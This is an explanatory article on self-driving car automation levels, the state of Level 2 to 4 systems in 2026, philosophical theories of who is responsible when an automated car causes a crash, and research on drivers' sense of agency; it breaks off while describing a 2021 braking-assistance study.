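# Automation, agency and driver disengagement in self-driving vehicles

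## What driving automation does and what it leaves to the driver

Driving automation uses sensors, software and motors to do some or all of the driving continuously, not just in an emergency. Most systems on sale today steer the car and hold its speed while the driver stays responsible for watching the road. A few let the driver look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. Everyone in a driverless taxi is a passenger.

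A self-driving car that still needs a driver leaves that person with very little to do. People in that position tend to withdraw their attention from the road and the driving task, which is called driver disengagement, and they may then miss an error or take over too late. Dividing the work this way also makes it hard to say who is driving, because the person in the seat, the software that turns the wheel and the company that wrote the software can each seem to be the one acting.

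### Who does what

Engineers and US regulators classify driving automation on a six-level scale from SAE International, an engineering society. The society's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) breaks driving into steering, controlling speed, detecting and interpreting what is on the road, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car visible and its intentions clear to others. It excludes choosing the destination and route. It also treats the fallback separately. The fallback is what a person or the system must do when equipment fails or the car reaches conditions it was not designed for, and a system that can drive may still be unable to do this.

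| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, who becomes the driver | Limited |
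| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only sustained driving work counts toward a car's level of automation. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with nothing else is at Level 0. A car with conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic, is also at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the car in front, is Level 1.

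At Level 2, the car makes all the routine movements and the driver's work is almost entirely mental. The driver has to keep watching because the system can recognise only some of what it encounters. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an example from BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, but a driver who does not know about this limit has no particular reason to suspect it.

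Suppose, by contrast, that a Level 3 car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam and comes to a crash scene it cannot get past. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. Whether several seconds are enough depends on takeover time, the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. If nobody responds, some cars will brake to a stop in their lane and switch on the hazard lights, but the definition of Level 3 does not require this.

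The person has no duty to watch until the request comes. SAE International asks only for "receptivity", which it illustrates with a fire alarm that someone can notice without having monitored it. But the person must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to the left, even if no request comes.

A Level 4 car must handle its own faults. After a serious one, it might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. A passenger has no duty to respond and can sleep throughout.

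The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can determine the level from outside. A level therefore describes roles. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, and somebody who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still the person who is supposed to take over. Driver disengagement is a gap between the assigned role and what the person is doing, so it cannot be inferred from the level. Each level applies to a feature rather than to the whole car. One car may have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

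SAE International also rejects fractional and qualified levels because it says they blur the division of roles between the driver and the system. Analysts and carmakers still use "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" for systems that change lanes or handle city streets. These systems are Level 2, and the driver has to watch the road while using them.

### The conditions a system is built for

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it to work in. These may include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the time of day and a boundary on the map. A system's level is hard to interpret without knowing these conditions. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather would be much harder to build. A self-driving taxi that works only in one part of a city is at Level 4 rather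 than Level 5, however well it drives there.

The level of automation also determines who is responsible for keeping the system within its operating limits. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must prevent themselves from operating outside their specified conditions. At Level 2, the driver judges whether it is appropriate to switch the system on, although the manufacturer can add restrictions. Ford allows hands-free BlueCruise only on certain limited-access highways and at speeds of up to 80 mph. The hands-on version is not restricted by road type, and the NTSB gives its maximum cruising speed as 113 mph.

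### Hands, eyes and the steering wheel

"Hands-free" and "eyes-off" concern different driver duties. A hands-free Level 2 system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road, and a camera usually monitors whether they do. An eyes-off system, which is Level 3 or above, removes the duty to watch. It may still require hands on the wheel. In mainland China, according to S&P Global, the rules forbid hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. Press coverage often confuses the terms. For example, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) describes an eyes-off system.

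Driving automation systems also differ in whether the driver and the car take turns driving, which is called traded control, or steer at the same time, which is called shared control. Under shared control, the car's path depends on both inputs. Level 3 is designed for traded control, while Level 2 systems vary. Hands-free BlueCruise stays active while the driver steers, as long as the car remains in its lane, so control is shared during that time. The Mercedes-Benz motorway system reviewed in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* is closer to traded control. The reviewer had to grab the wheel when the car began to change lanes into the path of a faster one. The system did not resist, but after such an override it often took 10 to 20 seconds before hands-free driving was available again.

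Neither term quite fits ordinary Level 2 driving, in which the car moves the wheel and the driver only supervises. This is one reason to be wary of asking who "has control". SAE International avoids the phrase altogether because "control" can mean an engineering loop, a legal status or the authority to overrule.

"Disengagement" is also ambiguous. The NTSB uses it both for a driver's withdrawal from the driving task, which it found in both crashes it investigated, and for BlueCruise switching off. When Engadget's reviewer counted at least half a dozen "disengagements" in a drive of about 45 minutes, he meant that the car repeatedly returned control to him. "System deactivation" is a clearer term for this second meaning, whether the driver or the automation causes it. The distinction matters because the two can happen together, when a system deactivates just as its driver has stopped paying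 attention.

### What is on the road in late 2026

In China, the largest car market, 70.5 percent of new passenger cars had Level 2 automation by July 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Hands-free versions are spreading elsewhere. Ford executives said in January that drivers had covered more than a billion miles with BlueCruise in 18 countries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *At CES, Automakers Push Software-Defined Vehicles and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Mercedes plans to release a system for approved highways at up to 85 mph, with early access for some Californian customers this December and a national launch in spring, according to DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

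Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2, despite its name. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said on December 3 that it had 1.7 million paying users. A day later, after a partial approval, it reached customers in China as "Tesla Assisted Driving", which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It has approval in twelve European countries, and an EU-wide vote is due on December 15, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026).

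Carmakers have pulled back from Level 3, at least in Europe and the United States. Mercedes brought its Drive Pilot system to American buyers in 2023, and it remains the only Level 3 system to have gone on sale there. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that customers paid $2,500 a year, on top of the hardware, for eyes-off driving at up to 40 mph, in clear daylight, on particular stretches of highway in California and Nevada. In Germany the system's speed limit eventually rose to 95 km/h, but weather and geography still restricted its use. Mercedes has left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and Stellantis shelved one in 2025 before selling it.

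The usual explanations are cost, narrow operating conditions, liability and weak demand, which are connected. According to S&P Global, the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, so it has good reason to keep the conditions narrow. Narrow conditions make the feature nearly useless to someone who wants to read on the way to work. The sensors and computers cost much the same regardless, and in Germany the feature was priced at €6,000 to €7,000 even though it often switched itself off. Regulation is another obstacle, because a United Nations rule now permits Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to write it into national law, and few have. A McKinsey survey put the cost of developing a motorway Level 3 system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the figure for a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

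Some executives and experts have a more basic objection, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). They think passing control back and forth between a car and a distracted person is unsafe or unworkable. The withdrawals are poor evidence for this view. BMW and Mercedes cite profit and usefulness, not drivers who failed to take over, and systems that ran mostly in slow traffic for few owners could not have tested the objection very hard.

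In February, a Mercedes spokesperson promised an improved Level 3 system within a few years. By November, Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that Mercedes had moved too early and would go directly to Level 4 some time after 2030. Other carmakers are planning Level 3 systems. Ford plans eyes-off driving on affordable electric models from 2028, General Motors will begin with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Honda has also announced plans.

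China is moving faster, though from a small base. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars. Changan's may use the system at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing, according to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permission in China to test Level 3 system*. By mid-October 2026 the Arcfox fleet had covered just over 150,000 km, very little for judging safety. Tests are now reaching motorway speed. BAIC and Huawei began trials at up to 120 km/h in November, and BYD announced a permit for the same speed on December 3, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports. National requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 are due to take effect on July 1, 2027, according to *Первый китайский автопроизводитель начал испытания автопилота уровня L3* (2026). Mass production is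 still ahead, with Changan planning it for the same year and a BYD executive speaking of 2028.

Driverless taxis are already a working business. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives more than 500,000 rides a week in about a dozen US cities, according to *Tesla*, an article in the Austrian magazine trend. Its cars had driven over 200 million miles by August. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles on December 2, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes driving under human supervision. The doubt is reasonable, because Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, attributes this to the company's reluctance to give California the data the state requires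 for anything above Level 2.

Owners of ordinary Teslas are waiting for the same freedom from supervision. Musk told shareholders on December 3 that owners would very soon be able to fall asleep in the car and wake at their destination. Tesla made a narrower, more specific commitment in October. It said it would offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars from the second quarter of 2027, with owners adding their vehicles to Tesla's taxi fleet, and only in the zones where that fleet operates. Those zones are growing, and the one in Austin now covers 690 square miles.

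Tesla has also begun to offer selected private buyers the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Nobody inside such a car can take over, but people may still have a part in the journey. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The assistant makes this decision, while the system does all the driving.

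## Who or what acts when a car drives itself

An automation level defines duties, but it leaves open who acts when the car does something. Suppose a car driving itself along a motorway moves into the next lane and hits a motorcyclist its sensors missed, injuring the rider. The car gives no warning beforehand. If it was at Level 2, the driver should have been watching, but she was looking at her phone. If it was at Level 3, the person in the driver's seat was reading, as the manufacturer allowed, and received no takeover request. If it was at Level 4, the only person on board was asleep in the back.

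Philosophers disagree about who or what acts when a self-driving car changes lanes and its rider is injured. Some attribute the action to the car, some to the driver and the car together, and others to people who used the car as a tool. The answer affects who is morally responsible for the injuries, although public opinion and the law may place responsibility elsewhere.

### The car as the agent

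Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, starts from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A responsible person must control what she is doing and know what she is doing. The user of a self-driving car does not control it and has little idea what it will do next. Coeckelbergh therefore regards her as a passenger, and passengers are not responsible for what a driver does.

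Coeckelbergh assumes that "all agency is entirely transferred to the machine", as quoted in Nyholm (2017), *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. This is reasonable for a sleeping passenger at Level 4, but not for Level 2 cars, whose drivers can turn the wheel at any moment and have a duty to watch. Coeckelbergh allows for such cars, but he worries that their drivers will pay less attention and lose some of their skill, and so meet the two conditions less well even when they are driving.

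If the car alone acts, it may turn out that nobody is responsible. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argued this about autonomous weapons. Adapted from Nyholm's summary to the lane change, the argument goes like this:

1. The programmers could not fully predict or control what the car would do, so it would be unfair to blame them.
2. The user's instructions did not determine that the car would change lanes at that moment, so it would be unfair to blame her.
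3. The car cannot suffer, so it makes no sense to blame or punish it.
4. There is no other candidate, so nobody can fairly take the blame.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which something does harm and we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for it.

The first two steps do not establish a responsibility gap on their own, because a machine's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the people behind it. Nyholm imagines a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner can neither predict nor control it, yet we would hold him responsible if he chose to use it and it hurt someone. A gap arises only if the machine is an agent in a strong enough sense to relieve the people behind it of responsibility, much as another adult's free decision would.

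Coeckelbergh's later work allows a less absolute view. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) point out that the usual conditions for responsibility, such as autonomy and judgement, come in degrees, and that responsibility therefore must too. A Level 2 driver who looks up every few seconds could then be partly responsible, and we would not have to decide whether agency had passed to the car.

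### The driver and the car as partners

Nyholm thinks the car is an agent, though not an independent one. He classifies agents by what they can do, setting aside the question of whether they have intentions, and describes four kinds in order of sophistication:

- A basic agent pursues a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings. A simple robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket would qualify.
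- A principled agent also follows rules about how it may pursue its goal.
- A supervised and deferential agent does all this under an authority that can stop it or take over.
- A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct, and can defend or change that conduct for reasons.

On this scale, a self-driving car is a supervised and deferential agent. It uses its sensors and an internal model of the road to reach a destination, it follows traffic rules, and the person inside or the engineers who update its software can always overrule it. It cannot discuss its reasons or take responsibility for what it does.

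For Nyholm, whether such an agent acts alone depends on whose goal it is pursuing. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If her parents tell her to rake leaves and check that she does it properly, they are acting together with her, even if she does most of the work. The car is like the child raking leaves, because its user chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide how it should behave on the way. In Nyholm's words, the humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the car does.

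The humans are then responsible. Nyholm compares the driver to an adult who robs a bank with a child, lets the child carry the gun, and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible even if he does little of the work.

Nyholm uses two crashes in 2016 as models for assigning responsibility when cars drive themselves. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver, the company said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm accepts that reasoning when the driver is supervising the car and would take over if needed. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google admitted some responsibility. Nyholm thinks that makers who monitor a car and keep revising its software are the main people responsible for how it performs.

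A privately owned car that receives software updates fits both descriptions. Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the car, who can stop it or take over, whose preferences its driving style reflects, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that these may be different people. In the Level 2 lane change, the driver could have stopped the car and was best placed to see the rider. The manufacturer decided how large a gap the car needs before it moves over, and its engineers understand the software. Each has a relationship with the car, but they have no shared project.

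People can share responsibility even when it is unclear how to divide it, just as two people who cannot agree on how to split a bill still owe the money. De Jong's stronger argument, which draws on the philosopher John Danaher, is that people want to blame someone in proportion to the harm, but each person involved may deserve only a little blame, and the shares may not add up to enough. Danaher calls it a retribution gap when people want to punish somebody and there is no suitable target. It is debatable whether such a gap is a moral failure or just a frustrated wish, and de Jong takes no position on whether the wish is justified.

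### When the supervisor is not watching

Nyholm's verdict on the Tesla-style case applies to a person who "is supervising the driving, and would take over" if necessary. The driver with the phone was not supervising, and she would not have taken over, because she did not know there was anything to react to.

Nyholm's definition of a supervised agent is looser. It requires an authority who can stop the agent, and a distracted driver can still stop the car in the sense that the brake is within reach. So the car is still a supervised agent, but its driver no longer fits the case in which Nyholm holds her responsible.

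Nyholm could reply that supervision is a role. A lifeguard who falls asleep is still on duty, which is why we blame her. He leaves room for this reply, because he says that some responsibilities come from a person's role or from ownership and do not require direct control. The driver is then responsible for failing to watch. But it is hard to see how she and the car changed lanes together. The partnership was supposed to explain why she must answer for what the car does, but her breach of duty now explains that without it.

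Calling the engineers supervisors does not help much either. They can study the lane change afterwards and improve the software, but they cannot stop it while it is happening. De Jong notes that Andreas Matthias, who wrote about the responsibility gap in 2004, used "supervision" in a stricter sense than Nyholm. Matthias was concerned with machines that no human can check while they are running, because they work too fast or have information that the human lacks. Supervision in this stricter sense could have protected the motorcyclist.

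Nyholm's best option is probably to use his own point about the randomising device. Someone who switches on a Level 2 system and then picks up her phone has chosen to run a known risk, and she is responsible for the result. That seems right, but it doesn't depend on the idea that she and the car are collaborating, since we would say the same of someone who left a lawnmower running near children.

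The driver therefore still has a duty to supervise the car, but may not actually be supervising it. This is awkward for Nyholm because he deliberately starts from normal cases, in which the technology works as intended, and drivers' attention often lapses in those cases. He accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. A driver who stops watching a motorway for a few seconds loses control in a similar way on a smaller scale, although this driver could have looked up, unlike someone facing a runaway robot.

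### The car as an instrument

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that self-driving cars are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Two friends who go for a walk together are doing something different from two strangers who happen to walk side by side, because the friends share an intention. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. On Margaret Gilbert's theory, people who share an intention have obligations to each other, and a car cannot have obligations. John Searle treats shared intention as a basic biological phenomenon, which also excludes cars. Michael Bratman's theory is more promising for Nyholm because it asks for less. On Bratman's conditions, a driver and a car share the intention of driving home if:

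1. each intends that the two of them drive home;
2. each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through plans that fit together;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

The car does not meet even the first condition. To do its job, it needs only the goal of reaching an address, and the driver needs only the intention of using the car to get there. Köhler finds that Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to hierarchies still requires both parties to intend the joint activity, so he thinks it would not help Nyholm to answer that he has in mind a hierarchy in which the human gives the orders. Köhler claims only that most machines will not need to meet the conditions, not that no machine could.

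Köhler proposes thinking of the car as an instrument that people use, like a trained animal. A person who breeds and sells police dogs must train them well, make sure that handlers can control them and warn buyers of the risks. The handler must keep the dog from hurting bystanders. Carmakers and drivers have similar but stricter duties, because people have more control over a car than over a dog. These duties do not depend on whether the instrument is an agent. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each have a five percent chance of injuring a bystander, Köhler sees no moral difference between using one and using the other.

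This account still applies when the driver is distracted, because it doesn't depend on her having supervised the car. She used a dangerous instrument carelessly. If the manufacturer knew that drivers would look away and did little about it, the manufacturer was careless too.

Köhler does not see unpredictability as a serious difficulty either. If nobody can predict what a machine will do and it could hurt people, using it is reckless. If a machine is reliable but still carries a small risk, those who knowingly accept that risk will often be responsible for the harm. If the risk was low enough and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the harm an accident rather than a responsibility gap, because nobody ought to be responsible for it. This is partly a matter of definition. Such an accident is a gap in the broad sense that nobody can fairly be blamed, but Köhler's definition also requires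 that somebody ought to be responsible.

Calling a crash an accident may still excuse the manufacturer too easily. A risk that is tiny for one driver on one journey becomes a near certainty across millions of cars, and the company knows this when it sells them. The comparison with animals is also limited, because a dog handler gets to know the dog, whereas a software update can change how a car behaves overnight. Köhler says further research is needed to work out the exact duties of makers and users, and much of the disagreement about real crashes is likely to concern those duties.

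### Whether a user can owe a duty to intervene

A driver can be careless only if watching was something she could reasonably do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that this will remain true as cars improve. Their argument has four steps:

1. When the state blames someone for causing a death through inattention, the accusation must be true, and it is true only if that person had a real chance to prevent the death.
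2. Once cars drive at least as safely as the average person, dangerous moments will be rare and will usually come without warning.
3. People typically cannot stay alert for such moments, or react to them in time.
4. Blaming a user for failing to intervene would therefore be a form of defamation.

To show how rare these moments might be, they cite German figures from 2005 to 2009, when cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million km. An idle user of a somewhat safer car would be watching for something that happens about once in 2 million km, which is more than a century of driving at 15,000 km a year.

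The argument is about fully autonomous cars, so it does not show that today's Level 2 drivers have no duty to watch. Level 2 systems also need correcting much more often than cars crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to intervene as an interim solution, as long as it makes driving safer than leaving the car to itself. If automation cut accidents by 15 percent and watchful drivers cut deaths by another 15 percent, they think drivers would be morally obliged to watch. The duty therefore weakens as the system improves. The difficult period is before the system is fully reliable, when it works well enough to make watching tedious but still needs a driver to watch it.

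Their first step also separates two accusations that are easily confused: that the driver was wrong not to watch, and that her inattention caused the injury. Suppose the car signalled for three seconds before it changed lanes. A watchful driver could have checked her mirror and held the wheel, so the distracted driver's inattention led to the injury. Now suppose the car swerved and hit the rider within half a second. We may still blame the driver for being on her phone, but a watchful driver would probably have hit the rider too, so it would be false to say that her inattention caused the injury.

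Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose that once people can no longer intervene effectively, all users should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on distance driven. They reason that every user takes much the same risk, and the one whose car hits somebody is just unlucky. This would pay for the rider's treatment but leave the rider with no one to blame, and Nyholm suspects that many people would find it insufficient for that reason.

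### Human control without continuous driving

A person can control a machine without touching it or even being present. This idea underlies meaningful human control, a standard that became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed this standard into a philosophical theory and suggested how it might apply to cars. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no meaningful control over the result.

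Tracking is one of two conditions in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory. It requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system should behave differently. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a car that avoids occupied lanes only because it detects large vehicles could respond correctly to lorries for years and then miss a motorcycle.

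The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) explain in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that partial automation can easily fail the tracing condition. The manufacturer may know the system's limits but pass all responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions, while the driver may know that she is responsible but badly overestimate the car or her own ability to take over. Neither has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires.

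Tracing also deals with the distracted driver better than Nyholm's partnership does. Her responsibility goes back to her decision to pick up her phone. If her mind had wandered after an hour of uneventful driving, there might be no such decision, and responsibility could then go back to the people who gave her a task that humans do badly.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop the tracking condition by ordering reasons according to how closely they influence what the car does. The intention to steer right is close, the plan to get home is more distant, and traffic law is more distant still. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car responded to its driver's close intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked, but not to his more distant intention to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry or that he was in no position to intervene, so it did not slow down and stop. They conclude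 that better automation could have given the driver more control.

In an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, John's car is driving him home when it reaches the scene of a crash, and he wants to keep going. The car disables the pedals and the steering wheel, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help. Its rule is to obey the closest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one, and John's wish to keep going conflicts with the more distant legal duty to help. The car can be under meaningful human control in their sense even though the person inside has almost no control over it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this design, and they say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons should win.

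Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet their conditions for meaningful human control while serving a bad purpose. If a carmaker and its customers both like assertive lane changes that leave little room for motorcycles, a car that drives this way may be faithfully responding to, or "tracking", their reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the system must instead respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that really do count for or against an action. The paper also argues that the theory must treat some reasons as belonging to particular people if tracking is to help decide who is responsible. The theory would then conflict with many forms of consequentialism, on which everyone has the same reason to prevent a motorcyclist's injury.

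Researchers have more recently tried to measure meaningful human control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator, on a task much like the lane-change example. The car held 50 km/h while it overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated trials, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision. Half of these trials used shared control and half used traded control, in which the automation gave way when the driver applied enough force to the wheel and resumed once the driver let go.

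When drivers shared the steering, they reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner and kept a slightly larger margin from the motorcyclist. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers had to define a reaction differently in the two modes. Slower reactions went with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver's report that she had enough control is therefore weak evidence that she did.

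The experiment also supports Köhler's case against collaboration. The automation followed a prerecorded path and took no account of the driver's intentions, so two forces could act on one steering wheel without a shared plan. But the experiment is a limited test of supervision, because the drivers had good reason to pay attention. The experimenters had warned them, mostly students and researchers in their twenties and early thirties, that the automation might fail, and it then failed in every automated trial.

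### The lane change at each level

| Account | Level 2, driver on her phone | Level 3, no takeover request | Level 4, passenger asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car acts (Coeckelbergh, Sparrow) | Poor fit, since the driver keeps some agency | The car acted, and the user is not responsible | The same, with a responsibility gap if the makers are also excused |
| Partnership (Nyholm) | The driver is responsible, if supervision is a role | Mainly the manufacturer | The manufacturer or fleet operator |
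| Instrument (Köhler) | The driver was careless, and perhaps the manufacturer too | The manufacturer if it was careless, otherwise an accident | The manufacturer or operator if careless, otherwise an accident |
| Duty to intervene (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin) | The driver, if she could have prevented it | Users share the cost | Users share the cost |
| Meaningful human control (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | The driver, if responsibility traces back to her choice to look away | Depends on whether someone at the manufacturer understood the limits and accepted responsibility | The same, for the manufacturer or operator |

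Nobody in this literature discusses exactly these cases, so the table shows each writer's reasoning applied to them. Nyholm's account is especially hard to apply to the Level 3 case. The user starts the journey but neither supervises it nor has a duty to. She would take over if the car prompted her, but it did not. Different people initiate, supervise and manage the journey, and the case for holding her responsible rests on her choice to use the car. That choice seems blameless if the manufacturer told her that she could read.

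For the same reason, a Level 3 user who looks away is not careless in Köhler's sense unless she ignored an obvious sign of trouble. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection to blaming her is also strongest here, because she had no warning and no duty to look for one.

At Level 4 the passenger has done no more than someone who takes a taxi, and attention shifts to the company. The remaining disagreement is about a company that tested the car thoroughly and left very little risk. In that case, Köhler could call the collision an accident and hold nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask whether anyone at the company had understood the car's limits and accepted responsibility for them. If nobody had, the car was already outside meaningful human control before the collision.

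## Whether drivers feel that they are the ones driving

The person in the driver's seat has her own impression of who is driving, which can differ from the answer philosophers reach by looking at control, roles and duties. She may feel that she steered around a lorry when the car did most of the steering, or feel like a passenger while she still has all the duties of a driver. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, argue that drivers who lose this sense may disengage from driving and rely too much on the car.

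Healthy people rarely doubt that they are moving their own arms, but the feeling of controlling something outside the body is easier to disturb. The usual explanation, called the comparator model, is that the brain predicts what an action will look and feel like and compares the prediction with what happens. A driver who turns the wheel left expects the car to go left, and when it does, she feels that she caused the turn. If the car hesitates or goes elsewhere, the feeling weakens.

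The comparator model can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes feel that they control movements they did not make. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues had people stand still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them reached forward and made arm movements. Those who heard each movement described just before it happened reported some control over the helper's hands. Wen and colleagues therefore suspect that drivers who share the driving with a car can keep their sense of agency as long as the car does what they intended, even if they did not predict its exact motion.

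### Ratings and intentional binding

Researchers can ask people to rate how much control they felt, often on a scale from 1 to 7. But people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them.

Intentional binding is a less direct measure. When people deliberately do something that has an effect, they tend to perceive the action and the effect as closer together in time than they were. Researchers take a greater shortening of the perceived interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

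Suppose a driver presses a button and hears a chime 500 ms later. Over many trials, she estimates the gap at 410 ms on average, an error of −90 ms. In other trials, she doesn't press anything, and the chime follows 500 ms after a light comes on. She estimates that gap at 460 ms, an error of −40 ms. The binding is the further 50 ms by which her own action shortens her estimate.

An older method measures the same effect in two parts. The driver watches a fast clock hand and reports where it was when she pressed the button or heard the chime. Compared with trials in which each event occurs alone, she might place the press 15 ms later and the chime 35 ms earlier, which again adds up to 50 ms. Both methods are noisy, need many trials, and require interrupting the task to question the driver, so neither can track her sense of agency from moment to moment.

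### Less to do, less felt control

The best-known experiment on automation and binding used an autopilot. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, recruited 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying. They watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way, and the heading then had to change. The system always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

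| Automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Low | System | Person | Person |
| High | System | System | Person |
| Full | System | System | System |

A message then told the participants whether the manoeuvre had worked. It came 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the command, and they estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

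With each step up in automation, the estimated delays grew longer, which means less binding, and the ratings dropped. Within each person, longer estimates tended to go with lower ratings (the average correlation was −0.84), although each correlation rests on only four pairs of numbers. At the shortest delay, automation made no reliable difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task. That makes the result hard to apply to steering, because a car normally responds to the wheel in much less than 750 ms.

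A little help from a computer may not reduce people's sense of agency. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people move a mouse pointer onto a target. People still showed binding when the help was mild, even though they knew they were being helped. Binding dropped significantly at medium and high levels of help.

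### Help that people take for their own work

Whether drivers feel that they are the ones driving depends only partly on how much the car does. In Wen, Yun and colleagues' *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (2021), 19 young men drove a simulator at about 60 km/h until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed. In half of the trials, the driver's car began braking automatically 100 ms later, whereas drivers in pilot tests took about 700 ms to react. The researchers had told the drivers to slow down in this situation, so the assistance did what the drivers were trying to do, only sooner.

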